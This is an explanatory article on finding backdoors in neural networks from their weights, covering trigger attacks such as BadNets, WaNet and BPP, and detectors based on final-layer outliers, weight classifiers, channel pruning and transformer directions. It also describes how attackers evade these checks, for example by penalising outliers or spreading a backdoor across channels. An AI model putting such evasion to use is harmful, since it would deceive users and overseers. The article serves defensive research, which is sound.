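# The limits of finding backdoors by inspecting a neural network's weights

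## What is a backdoor, and what does it mean to look for one in the weights?

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger is a pattern, a word or some other property that the attacker chose in advance. Without it, the network works as its users expect. Researchers also call backdoors "trojans", and have studied them mostly in image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, and more recently in language models.

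The standard image example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg's *BadNets* (2017). They took photographs of US traffic signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto some of the stop signs, relabelled those signs as speed limits, and trained a sign detector on the result. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary photographs its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered photographs. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

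The survey *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024) gives a language example, in which a model judges whether a text is positive or negative. The attacker inserts the meaningless strings "cf" and "bb" into some training texts and labels those texts negative. A model trained on them will answer "negative" whenever one of the strings appears, whatever the rest of the text means. The trigger can also be subtler, such as a sentence structure or a Biblical style.

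"Speed limit" and "negative" are the target classes here, the outputs that the attacker wants. An attacker wants a high attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model outputs the target class, and high clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A backdoored model f satisfies f(x) = y for a clean input x with correct label y, and f(B(x)) = c(y), where the function B adds the trigger and c(y) is the target class. In an "all-to-one" attack, c(y) is the same class for every input. In an "all-to-all" attack, c(y) is the class after y in the list, so no single class stands out as the target.

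Testing the model on a held-out set of normal images won't reveal the backdoor to a buyer, because none of the images contains the trigger and the model's accuracy on them looks normal. When Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in a classifier of handwritten digits, its error on normal images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

The backdoor must still be somewhere in the model. A network consists of layers, and each layer computes a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i), where a_{i−1} is the previous layer's outputs, or activations, and φ is a fixed non-linear function. Training adjusts the numbers w_i and b_i, which are the model's parameters, loosely called its weights. The simplest way to build a backdoor would be to add a second network that detects the trigger, but the user normally fixes the architecture, so the attacker has to fit the trigger detector into the same weights that perform the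 normal task. In the traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

Running a network on triggered images can reveal the neurons that recognise the trigger, but a defender does not have those images. Weight-based detection means judging from a model's parameters alone whether it has a backdoor, without running it or knowing the trigger. Defenders hope that the neurons that recognise the trigger leave some statistical mark in the weights. But networks without backdoors also contain neurons for rare and peculiar features, and nothing in the file labels a neuron as malicious.

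### Who plants it

An attacker with more access can do more about those marks. The weakest attacker can only poison the training data. The victim does the training, so this attacker shapes the weights only indirectly. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set, such as an insider on a data-collection team. Adding about 50 poisoned pictures to some 600,000 backdoored a face-recognition system with an ASR above 90%.

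An attacker who controls training has far more options. A contractor who trains a model for a client has this control, as does anyone who uploads a pre-trained model for others to download. The attacker can change the loss function (the quantity that training minimises), add training stages, and keep adjusting the model until it looks right by whatever measure they expect a defender to use.

An attacker can also edit the finished weights directly. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks that flip selected bits of the parameters in a computer's memory. It also lists one that creates a path through the network, made of a single neuron in each layer except the last, without data or retraining. Liu and colleagues describe how attackers have used techniques for correcting a language model's stored facts to insert a backdoor by changing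 a small fraction of the weights.

In practice, these kinds of access overlap. The *BadNets* threat model allowed all of them, and one of the paper's experiments combined two. Gu and colleagues trained a backdoored network on US signs, multiplied the input weights of its trigger neurons by 20, and then retrained the later layers on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user would. Accuracy on triggered images fell to 45.1%, compared with 61.6% without the multiplication. The multiplication also lowered accuracy on clean images from 74.9% to 68.3%.

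### The triggers

Research on image backdoors often uses the same few attacks. Two of them, BadNets and TrojanNN, use patch triggers, which are visible patterns in one part of the image. In BadNets, the attacker chooses a fixed pattern and pastes it into the image. In TrojanNN, the attacker computes the pattern by picking a few neurons in an already trained network and adjusting the patch's pixels until it strongly excites them. The attacker then retrains the network to connect those neurons with the target class, so *BackdoorBench* (2024), a library of attacks and defences, classifies TrojanNN as an attack that needs control of training.

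The Blended attack, from Chen and colleagues, lays a faint picture over the whole image. The result is α·k + (1 − α)·x, where x is the original image, k is the overlay (a Hello Kitty cartoon, in the best-known version) and α is the overlay's opacity.

The WaNet attack (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) triggers a backdoor by slightly warping an image, without adding anything to it. The attacker randomly shifts the points of a coarse 4 × 4 grid, interpolates the shifts into a smooth warp, and applies that same warp to every image meant to trigger the backdoor. Networks trained on these images in the usual way reacted to small pixel artefacts instead of the warp. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a "noise mode", in which images with other random warps keep their correct labels, so that only the attacker's warp triggers the backdoor.

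BPP stands for bits per pixel. *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) reduces the image's colour depth, by default to 5 bits per channel, which leaves 32 shades instead of the usual 256. It then hides the resulting banding with dithering, which spreads each pixel's rounding error over its neighbours. The change is so small that a network has trouble learning it through normal training, so the attack also uses other small perturbations as counter-examples during training, which again requires control of training.

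With SSBA, the trigger differs from image to image. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a network built for steganography (hiding messages in pictures) to encode a short string as faint noise that depends on the picture. The attacker only poisons data, a tenth of the training set in the experiments. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) also makes a separate trigger for each image, using a generator network, and its training ensures that a trigger made for one image fails on another. Triggers that vary are not always faint, though. Wang and colleagues object that the input-aware attack makes large changes to the pixels.

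WaNet, BPP and SSBA use distributed triggers, which are slight changes spread over the whole image. Blended also covers the whole image, but with one fixed picture. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) groups Blended with the patches as a static trigger when comparing how networks process triggers.

### Stealthy to whom?

Papers on these attacks often describe them as stealthy, and the word has at least three meanings.

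Input-space stealth means that the triggered input looks normal to a person or to a filter that screens inputs. In Nguyen and Tran's test of WaNet, one such attack, people took 38.6% of the warped images for clean ones, against 8.7% of images with a patch. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 25 traffic-sign pictures and got 42.0% for WaNet and 50.7% for BPP, which is about what guessing would give. Blended scored only 1.4% and 2.3% in the two tests, although its inventors wanted a trigger that is hard to notice. How visible its trigger is depends heavily on α, the strength of the overlay. Chen and colleagues observed that a stronger overlay raises the ASR but is easier to see, and suggested a weak one for the poisoned training data and a strong one for the attack itself.

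Feature-space stealth means that triggered and clean inputs produce similar activations inside the network. Adap-patch, one of the attacks that Xu and colleagues review, aims for this. The attacker leaves the correct label on some of the triggered training images, varies the trigger during training, and uses a stronger version when attacking. The network's activations for triggered images then no longer form a separate cluster, though a person can still see the patch. According to Xu and colleagues, people don't notice the triggers in WaNet and BPP, but the activations for triggered and clean images separate clearly.

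Parameter-space stealth means that the weights of a backdoored model look like those of a clean one. Xu and colleagues built an attack called Grond for this purpose. While training the backdoor, Grond repeatedly prunes the neurons that look most suspicious, which spreads the backdoor thinly across the network.

When researchers call an attack stealthy without further comment, they usually mean that it is hard to detect in the input space or the feature space. Xu and colleagues examined 12 common attacks and found that their designers had concentrated on those two spaces and had barely tested the attacks against defences that examine parameters. Karayalçin and colleagues likewise call WaNet, SSBA and BPP "stealthier" because people cannot see their triggers. Invisible triggers do not in themselves hinder a detector that never looks at an input, and in some networks they are easier to find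 than visible ones.

### What each way of looking requires

Inspecting weights is one of several ways to check a model that somebody else has trained, and the alternatives ask for different things.

| Method | Weights | Clean data | Running the suspect | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-based detection | Yes | No | No | Often a reference model, or a collection of clean and backdoored models |
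| Trigger inversion | Yes | Usually | Yes | A guess about the form of the trigger |
| Activation analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes | For some methods, triggered inputs |
| Behavioural testing | No | Usually | Yes | Inputs that happen to set off the backdoor, or come close |

Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. The best-known version, Neural Cleanse, takes a set of clean images and, for each class, looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign all of them to that class. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the others, the method reports a backdoor. Li and colleagues pointed out that this assumes one trigger works on every image, and designed the SSBA attack to violate that assumption. Later versions search the network's internal features instead of the image's pixels, but they still need data. All five model-detection methods in the comparison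 by Xu and colleagues require clean samples.

Activation analysis runs the model and records how its neurons respond. For instance, it can find neurons that stay silent on all clean images and might respond to a trigger instead. Behavioural testing uses only the model's outputs, so it also works on an online service whose weights outsiders can't read. The simplest behavioural test is the accuracy check that a BadNet passes. STRIP is a more thorough test that lays other pictures over a suspicious input and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it tends to when a trigger is causing it. STRIP can only detect a backdoor once a triggered input arrives.

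Weight inspection avoids most of these demands. Karayalçin and colleagues describe a detector that uses no data and takes about a minute per model. This is useful for anyone screening many downloaded models, who may not have suitable images for each model's task. However, inspecting a suspect model from its weights alone can still require other models. Some methods subtract the weights of a trusted reference model, such as the public base model the suspect was fine-tuned from, and study the difference. Others train a second classifier on the weights of many models already known to be clean or backdoored, which somebody has to supply.

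### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each model a suspicion score. A common measure of how good these scores are is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. With ten models of each kind there are 100 pairs, and if the backdoored model scores higher in 90 of them, the AUC is 0.90. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

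To act on a score, an inspector also needs a threshold above which to flag a model. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that score above it. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but leaves more backdoored models unflagged.

A detector with a good AUC can still have an intolerable false positive rate. Suppose a defender sets the threshold on one family of networks and then scans another family in which every model, clean or backdoored, scores higher. The detector may still rank every backdoored model above every clean one, for an AUC of 1, yet flag all the clean models because their scores now exceed the threshold.

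A detector's results also depend on what the test counts as a backdoored model. In the collection that Karayalçin and colleagues used, some of the models with 1% poisoned training data reached an ASR of only about 40 to 70%. Missing one of these counts the same as missing a model with an ASR near 100%, even though its backdoor is weaker.

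## What marks does a backdoor leave in the weights, and how do detectors read them?

A backdoored network normally has the same architecture as a clean one, so the backdoor has to change the weights. During training, each poisoned image pushes the weights towards a shortcut, a computation that links the trigger to the target class and overrides the rest of the image.

The change to the weights also has a minimum size. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) gives a condition that any such change must meet to alter a classification: γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖. Here γ is the margin, the gap between the winning class's score and the next highest. ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the change, with all the weights treated as one long vector, and L is a constant that limits how fast the scores can change as the weights change. A larger margin therefore requires a larger minimum change.

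This condition is little help to an inspector. It limits only the total size of the change from a particular starting point, which the inspector may not have, and ordinary training changes the weights too.

The size of the weights in each layer can help reveal a backdoor even when their overall size does not. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tested both measures on image classifiers from a 2022 round of TrojAI, a series of backdoor-detection contests funded by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Backdoored networks might be expected to have larger weights overall, because they must react strongly to a small trigger, but overall size distinguished them from clean networks no better than chance. When a standard machine-learning classifier was given the size of the weights in each layer separately,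 it judged 64% of unseen networks correctly.

### An outlier in the final layer

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) examines only the last layer of image classifiers. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers z, its features. The last layer has one row of weights W_i for each class i, and the score of class i is the dot product W_i · z. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

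The argument for why a backdoor should show up here starts from how training adjusts a row. With the usual loss function, each step changes row i as follows:

W_i ← W_i + η (y_i − ŷ_i) z

Here η is the step size, y_i is 1 if the image has label i and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_i is the probability that the network currently assigns to class i. The bracket is positive only for images labelled i, so training adds the features of those images to row i and subtracts the features of all the others.

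A stop sign with a small sticker still looks mostly like a stop sign. Its features are z + Δ, where z comes from the original picture and Δ from the trigger. Because the attacker has given it the target label, training adds a positive multiple of z + Δ to the target row. If the attacker poisons pictures from every class, the target row accumulates features from every class, while each of the other rows accumulates only its own. In most image networks, the features have passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The features added to the target row are therefore never negative, and its average weight should rise above those of the other rows.

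To find such a row, Fields and colleagues used Dixon's Q test, a test from 1950 for a single outlier in a small sample. The inspector averages the weights in each row and computes

Q = (largest average − second-largest average) / (largest average − smallest average)

Q lies between 0 and 1. For a network with eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence, and the row with the largest average probably corresponds to the target class.

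The following example uses invented numbers, in thousandths. The network has eight classes, A to H, and the attacker's target is H.

| Invented network | Row averages, A to G | Row average, H | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −21, −18, −16, −15, −13, −12, −10 | −14 | 2/11 = 0.18 |
| Backdoored, last layer changes a lot | the same | 14 | 24/35 = 0.69 |
| Backdoored, last layer barely changes | the same | −9 | 1/12 = 0.08 |

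The test flags the second network and correctly identifies H. In the third network, training has also raised row H, which now has the largest average. But its lead is so small that Q is lower than in the clean network, so the test misses the backdoor.

Fields and colleagues found something similar in an age-estimation network backdoored with the TrojanNN attack. The target row had risen and the other rows had fallen, as the argument predicts, but the target row did not stand out because the change was small and the row had started out unusually low. The size of the change depends partly on where the attacker puts the backdoor. In two speech-recognition networks, TrojanNN raised the target row's average almost twice as much when the attacker used neurons in a late, fully connected layer as when the attacker used an earlier convolutional layer. The target row was a clear outlier in both networks.

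The main test covered 174 backdoored and 502 clean networks from TrojAI. The triggers were either solid-coloured polygons pasted onto the image or Instagram-style filters applied to the whole image. For polygons, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored networks and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Filters were harder to detect, perhaps because they alter features throughout the image and so leave less of the original for the target row to accumulate. The paper gives conflicting miss rates for filters at a 9% false positive rate, 2% in its running text and 16.3% in its list of thresholds. Its headline figure of 98% detection with under 4% false positives matches only the polygon result.

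Q also tended to be higher when the attacker had poisoned more of the training data, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters. Poisoning less data therefore tends to leave a fainter mark, but it usually makes the attack less effective.

The test made no mistakes on a smaller set of 60 traffic-sign networks, 20 of them clean. This set also helped to rule out class size as the reason the target row stands out, since poisoning adds images to the target class. The classes in this data set already ranged from 210 to 2,250 images, yet the clean networks had no notable outliers. In the backdoored networks, the target row stood out whether the attacker chose the smallest class or the largest.

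Fields and colleagues then tried to hide the outlier, as an attacker would, by adding a penalty to the training loss for any gap between the target row's average and the overall average. This worked. Clean accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%, drops that matter little to an attacker unless the buyer knows what accuracy to expect. But the penalty left a new mark by pushing many weights in the target row to nearly the same small negative value. An inspector would notice this in a plot of the row but not in its average.

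The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes the same test, with row sums instead of averages, as a lightweight and effective method against triggers that work on every class. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) also look for the backdoor in the last part of the network and need no data, but they probe that part at random instead of comparing averages.

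### The same test on models that read code

The final-layer test did not work on language models in the one direct replication. In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) examined backdoored versions of nine pre-trained models that process source code. The tasks were deciding whether a program has a security flaw and deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing. One trigger was a line of dead code, such as an assertion that is always true, and another was a renamed variable.

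The backdoors generally worked. With dead code as the trigger, the models that compared two pieces of code had attack success rates between 97% and 100%. But when Hussain and colleagues plotted the weights in the two rows of the last layer, the target row had not shifted in any of the models. They then retrained some models with everything frozen except the classifier, to force the backdoor into the part of the network they were inspecting. With renamed variables as the trigger, several of these models still reached attack success rates above 60%, and the plots of their weights again showed no major shift.

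Hussain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Their models are much larger than the image networks, so the backdoor may spread thinly over many weights. Their triggers are also subtler, so the models may need to change very little to learn them. The first reason fits the frozen models poorly, because only their classifiers could change.

A simpler reason may be that both tasks have only two classes. The target row then gains the features of just one other class, which gives it much less of an advantage than it would have among 43 traffic signs. Dixon's test can't help here either, because with two rows the second-largest average is also the smallest, so Q equals 1 for every network, clean or not. The original argument also requires features that are never negative, but features in language models can be negative. The replication is good evidence that the test fails on two-class code models,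 but it doesn't show how the test would do on a language model that sorts text into many classes.

### Learning the marks from examples

Huster and colleagues did not try to predict what a backdoor looks like. They took many networks already known to be clean or backdoored, treated every weight as a coordinate, and asked whether a flat boundary could separate the two groups. Their detector computes

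p = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·θ + b))

where θ is the list of a network's weights, v and b are numbers learned from the labelled networks, and p is the estimated probability of a backdoor. This is logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers there is. Most of the work goes into preparing θ.

A network can have hundreds of millions of weights, while the labelled collection may contain only a hundred or so networks, so the method first reduces the number of weights it considers. It tests which layers can separate clean from backdoored networks on their own and keeps the 25 best groups of weights. Without this step, an embedding table with 20 million entries could dominate the selection over a normalisation layer with 64, even if the smaller layer is more informative. Within those groups, the method computes an AUC for each weight and keeps the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5.

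If all the networks began as copies of one public model, the method also subtracts that model's weights from each network's. Subtraction alone does not help a linear classifier, because it shifts every network by the same amount, and a boundary shifted by that amount separates them just as well as before. It helps when the method also normalises the weights by dividing each group by its standard deviation. Without subtraction, the standard deviation mostly reflects the original model. After subtraction, it measures the size of the change, so dividing by it leaves only the change's pattern, and changes of (2, −1) and (4, −2) become identical. On TrojAI's question-answering round, the full method had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.90 without the reference model.

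Networks trained from random weights pose another problem, because their neurons have no fixed order. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. One training run may therefore put its trigger detector in the fifth neuron and another in the 212th. A classifier that compares weights position by position cannot match the two neurons. Huster and colleagues solved this by sorting the weights in each group by size, so that the hundredth number is always the hundredth smallest weight, wherever it came from. Sorting discards the location of each weight, but the method can still detect features such as a few unusually large weights in a layer.

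Fine-tuned networks mostly keep the arrangement of the model they started from. Positions mean roughly the same thing in each of them, and sorting throws that information away. The AUCs for seven groups of image classifiers show both effects:

| Networks | Starting weights | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, photographs in 10 classes | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
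| ResNet, photographs in 100 classes | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, TrojAI | Pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, TrojAI | Pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, TrojAI | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The four groups with random starting weights come from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition whose organisers designed the backdoors to evade detection. The last three rows make the drop in performance on pre-trained networks look more certain than it is, because both versions scored 0.99 when Huster and colleagues submitted them to TrojAI's own test server for the same round.

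Without sorting, the method did well in most of its TrojAI rounds. Its AUC was 0.96 for object detectors, 0.99 for image classifiers, and 1.00 and 0.89 in two rounds on reinforcement-learning agents. Other entrants generally tailored their methods to each round, whereas this method stayed the same. In round 13, however, it scored 0.52, barely above chance. The test collection in that round had different triggers and a different mix of models from the training collection. The best competitor, which used a form of trigger inversion, scored 0.93.

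The method can still work when the trigger is new. In a separate experiment, Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks to recognise items of clothing, some with a checkerboard trigger and some with a faint watermark. A detector trained on watermark backdoors but no checkerboard ones found the checkerboard backdoors with an AUC of 0.83 in one architecture and 0.97 in another. When the two triggers were swapped, the AUCs were 1.00 and 0.99. But the networks in this experiment were otherwise alike, unlike those in round 13.

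The method needs about 50 labelled networks of the same architecture to work well, though 20 were enough for the clothing networks. An earlier TrojAI round on language tasks had only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the detectors did poorly. Adding more labelled networks raised the average AUC to 0.77. On question answering, the hardest task, the detector did better on the simpler Electra and DistilBERT models than on RoBERTa.

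Huster and colleagues saw this as support for an existing conjecture that a network larger than its task requires can store a trigger without disturbing anything else, while one with no spare capacity has to alter weights that already serve another purpose. They suggested that developers could make backdoors easier to spot by using models no larger than necessary. The idea matches Hussain and colleagues' guess about large code models. But a comparison of three architectures on one task is weak evidence for it, since the architectures differ in more than size.

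### How strongly a channel can react

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, looked for suspicious parts of a network instead of judging it as a whole. A layer of a convolutional network contains many filters. Each filter scans the image for one pattern, and its output is called a channel. A small trigger can flip the final answer only if something in the network amplifies it, so the channels that detect the trigger should be unusually sensitive to changes in the image.

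The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity. For a function g, it is the smallest number L such that

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. If L is 10, then a change of size 1 in the input changes the output by at most 10. For channel k in layer l, Zheng and colleagues derived an upper limit on this constant from the weights alone:

L_k ≤ ‖w_k‖ · σ(W_1) · σ(W_2) · … · σ(W_{l−1})

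Here w_k contains the weights of the channel's filter, and σ(W_i) is the spectral norm of layer i, the largest factor by which that layer can stretch any input. The formula multiplies the most that each earlier layer could amplify a change by the most that the channel itself could amplify it. The ReLU functions between layers never amplify a change, so the formula leaves them out.

All channels in a layer share the same earlier layers, so comparing them requires only the norm of each channel's own filter. Zheng and colleagues approximated this by rearranging the filter's weights into a matrix and taking its spectral norm, σ_k. They included batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel, because a filter with modest weights can still produce a strong signal if the next step multiplies it. The rule is then to remove every channel for which

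σ_k > μ + u · s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of σ in that layer, and u is a setting. With invented numbers, if a layer has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and u is 3, the cut-off is 1.6. The method would delete a channel with a σ_k of 1.9 by setting its weights to zero.

To check whether sensitive channels are the backdoor's channels, Zheng and colleagues trained a network with the BadNets attack and ran it on the same images with and without the trigger. They called the average difference in a channel's output its trigger-activated change. Measuring this change requires the trigger, but it correlated strongly with the limit computed from the weights, and most of the channels with extreme changes also had abnormally high limits.

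Across seven attacks on a data set of small photographs, pruning lowered the average ASR from 98.7% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points. The ASR of WaNet, which warps images in a way people struggle to see, dropped from 99.7% to 0.6%. Pruning took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. But the best setting varied between architectures. A value of about 9 was best for one common network but did not work for the others, and a defender without the trigger cannot directly check whether a setting has worked.

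Zheng and colleagues built this rule to repair networks, which is easier than detecting backdoors. Someone repairing a suspect network can delete a few harmless channels with almost no damage. A detector cannot treat every channel the rule flags as evidence of a backdoor, because a clean network may also have channels far above their layer's average. Turning the rule into a detector would require measuring how often clean networks have such channels.

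A later retest gave more uneven results, even for repair. In their 2025 work on parameter-space stealth, Xu and colleagues applied the pruning rule to 12 common attacks. The table gives the ASR that remained after pruning for seven of them, on small photographs (CIFAR-10) and on larger ones in 200 classes (ImageNet200).

| Attack | ASR after pruning, CIFAR-10 | ASR after pruning, ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|
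| BadNets | 49.0% | 64.9% |
| Blended | 0.5% | 23.4% |
| WaNet | 2.1% | 99.8% |
| Input-aware | 0.7% | 84.5% |
| BPP | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Narcissus | 97.8% | 86.4% |
| SSDT | 1.2% | 94.0% |

Narcissus poisons images without changing their labels, and SSDT makes the trigger work only on certain source classes. On CIFAR-10, pruning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 10% for nine of the 12 attacks. On ImageNet200, six of the eight attacks that Xu and colleagues tested still had an ASR above 60% after pruning. The difference was starkest for WaNet, which pruning nearly removed from one set of networks but did not affect in the other.

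The backdoor may still have left a mark in these failures. Xu and colleagues also measured how much the trigger changed the activations of 512 neurons in networks with different backdoors, and the most reactive neurons changed far more than any in a clean network. A pruning rule based on weights can still miss such neurons if their filters have ordinary norms, or if other filters in the layer vary so much that the cut-off is too high.

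*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) reports that existing data-free detectors failed on most of the pre-trained models in a benchmark of more than 30,000 models. Data-free detectors can include those that run a model on artificial inputs as well as those that inspect only its weights, so this result does not directly give a failure rate for the methods described here.

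### What each method assumes about the attack

The final-layer test assumes that one trigger sends every class to a single target. In an all-to-all attack, each row gains the features of only one other class, so all the rows should rise together and none should stand out. An attack that works only on certain source classes should weaken the mark for a similar reason. The test also assumes that training changes the last layer enough to detect. An attacker can avoid such a change by editing or retraining only earlier layers.

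The linear classifier assumes nothing about the form of the trigger, but it does assume that the suspect network has the same architecture as the labelled networks, a similar training history, and an attacker who worked in a similar way. Detection can also depend on how intensively the attacker trained the model. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) found that detectors trained on examples of clean and backdoored models, and detectors based on trigger inversion, both did much worse when the attacker had trained more aggressively or more cautiously than the standard benchmarks do.

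Channel pruning can work against backdoors with more than one target class. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) of an all-to-all attack from 93.9% to 1.1%. It assumes that the backdoor depends on a few channels with much larger norms than their neighbours. An attacker can keep each channel below the cut-off by spreading the backdoor over many channels. The norm is also a worst-case limit over all possible changes to the image, so it can be high for a channel that reacts strongly to an edge or a colour unrelated to any trigger.

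## Why can a trigger that people cannot see be easier to find in the weights?

On CIFAR-10, channel pruning almost removed the WaNet backdoor, whose trigger is a warp that people can barely see. BadNets, which uses an obvious patch, still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 49% after pruning. Karayalçin and colleagues found a similar pattern in vision transformers, a different kind of image network. A detector that reads only the weights easily found the backdoors with two very faint triggers, WaNet and BPP, but failed on patches.

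Researchers have proposed two explanations for why a faint trigger might be easier to find. One applies only to transformers and the other could apply to any image network, but neither fits all the results.

### How a vision transformer carries a backdoor

A vision transformer cuts an image into squares, 16 pixels on a side in this study's main models, and turns each square into a list of numbers called a token. It adds a summary token, usually written [CLS], which does not correspond to any part of the image. All the tokens then pass through a series of blocks, 12 in these models. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately using the same weights. After the last block, the classifier uses only the summary token.

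Both parts of a block add their results to a token instead of replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Each part ends by multiplying by a matrix W, the output projection, which determines what the part can add. If c_i is the classifier's row of weights for class i, a summary token that points further along c_i gives that class a higher score. An early block can therefore move the running total directly towards one class, and that change will reach the classifier unless a later block cancels it.

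To check that backdoors work through such additions, Karayalçin and colleagues used the actual triggers, which an inspector would not have. They ran each network on pairs of images, x without the trigger and x_t with it, and averaged the difference in activations at each layer l:

r^l = average of (x_t^l − x^l)

They call this the backdoor direction. In 33 networks whose backdoors had an attack success rate of at least 90%, adding the direction to the activations of clean images at one chosen layer made the networks assign an average of 93.7% of those images to the target class. Subtracting it from the activations of triggered images restored the correct class for 53.8% of those images.

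They then removed the direction from the weights. With r̂ as the backdoor direction at the chosen layer, they replaced every matrix that writes to the residual stream with

W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

so that the matrix could no longer add anything along r̂. The average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The main exception was the Blended attack on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where one network still had an ASR of 53.9%. Patch backdoors disappeared just as WaNet's did. The output projections are thus a sensible place to look for either kind, but an inspector without the trigger does not know r̂.

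### The detector

The detector uses the classifier's rows in place of the unknown direction. Early blocks of an image network mostly respond to simple things such as edges and colours, so the first few blocks of a clean network should do little to push towards a class such as "truck". A backdoor is a shortcut to one class, so it might push towards that class in these early blocks.

For each class i, the inspector multiplies the row c_i by the output projections of the first n layers. Each entry of the result, c_iᵀW, belongs to one input of the projection. If the entry is large, that input pushes the token strongly towards or away from class i whenever it is active. The class's score is the number of large entries:

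s_i = number of entries of |c_iᵀW| above a threshold t, over the first n layers

The inspector then measures how far the highest score is ahead of the second-highest:

Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(standard deviation of all scores except s_top, t)

If Z is above 3, the detector reports a backdoor and names the top class as the target. Like Dixon's test on the final layer, it looks for one class that stands apart from the others.

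As an invented example, suppose that each token has only three numbers, that c_i is (0.6, −0.2, 0.1), and that one column of W is (0.5, 0.1, −0.3). Their dot product is 0.30 − 0.02 − 0.03 = 0.25. If t is 0.2, this entry adds one to the score of class i. Repeating the calculation for every column and for six classes, A to F, might give the following counts, where F is the attacker's target.

| Invented network | Counts, A to E | Count, F | Top minus second | Standard deviation of the others | Z |
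|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2, 3, 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Backdoored, early blocks push towards F | the same | 14 | 11 | 0.63 | 17.4 |
| Backdoored, only late blocks push towards F | the same | 4 | 1 | 0.63 | 1.6 |

The detector flags the second network and misses the third. The clean network comes close to the cut-off because the counts are so small that a lead of one is large compared with the spread.

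The paper's formula for the score counts the entries above t, as here, but its prose describes adding up their values. The difference matters most when hardly any entries exceed t. Suppose that only one entry in the network does, with a value of 0.25. The other classes all score zero, so their standard deviation is zero and the formula uses t instead. Counting gives Z = 1/0.2 = 5, so the detector flags the network, but adding gives Z = 0.25/0.2 = 1.25, and the network passes. Using t as a minimum makes more sense for sums, which have the same units as t, so the prose may be closer to what the researchers ran.

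### Which backdoors it found

Karayalçin and colleagues tested the detector on ready-made networks from BackdoorBench. Each had been trained on one of three sets of photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet), with 1%, 5% or 10% of the images poisoned. For each network, the researchers tried a grid of values for the number of layers n and the threshold t.

WaNet scored high for the correct class over much of the grid, and BPP was also easy to detect. SSBA, another faint trigger, was often borderline, with fewer settings that worked. TrojanNN showed no clear sign of a backdoor, and the researchers concluded that the method does not work at all on patch triggers. These patterns held roughly across all three data sets and all poisoning rates.

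The strength of the backdoors doesn't explain the difference. On CIFAR-100 with 5% poisoning, the detector missed TrojanNN, which had an attack success rate of 99.7%, but found WaNet, which had a rate of only 75.8%.

A detector with this blind spot could still be useful. Two earlier defences for vision transformers look for anomalies in attention patterns and work well only on patch triggers, so a method that finds WaNet and BPP would complement them.

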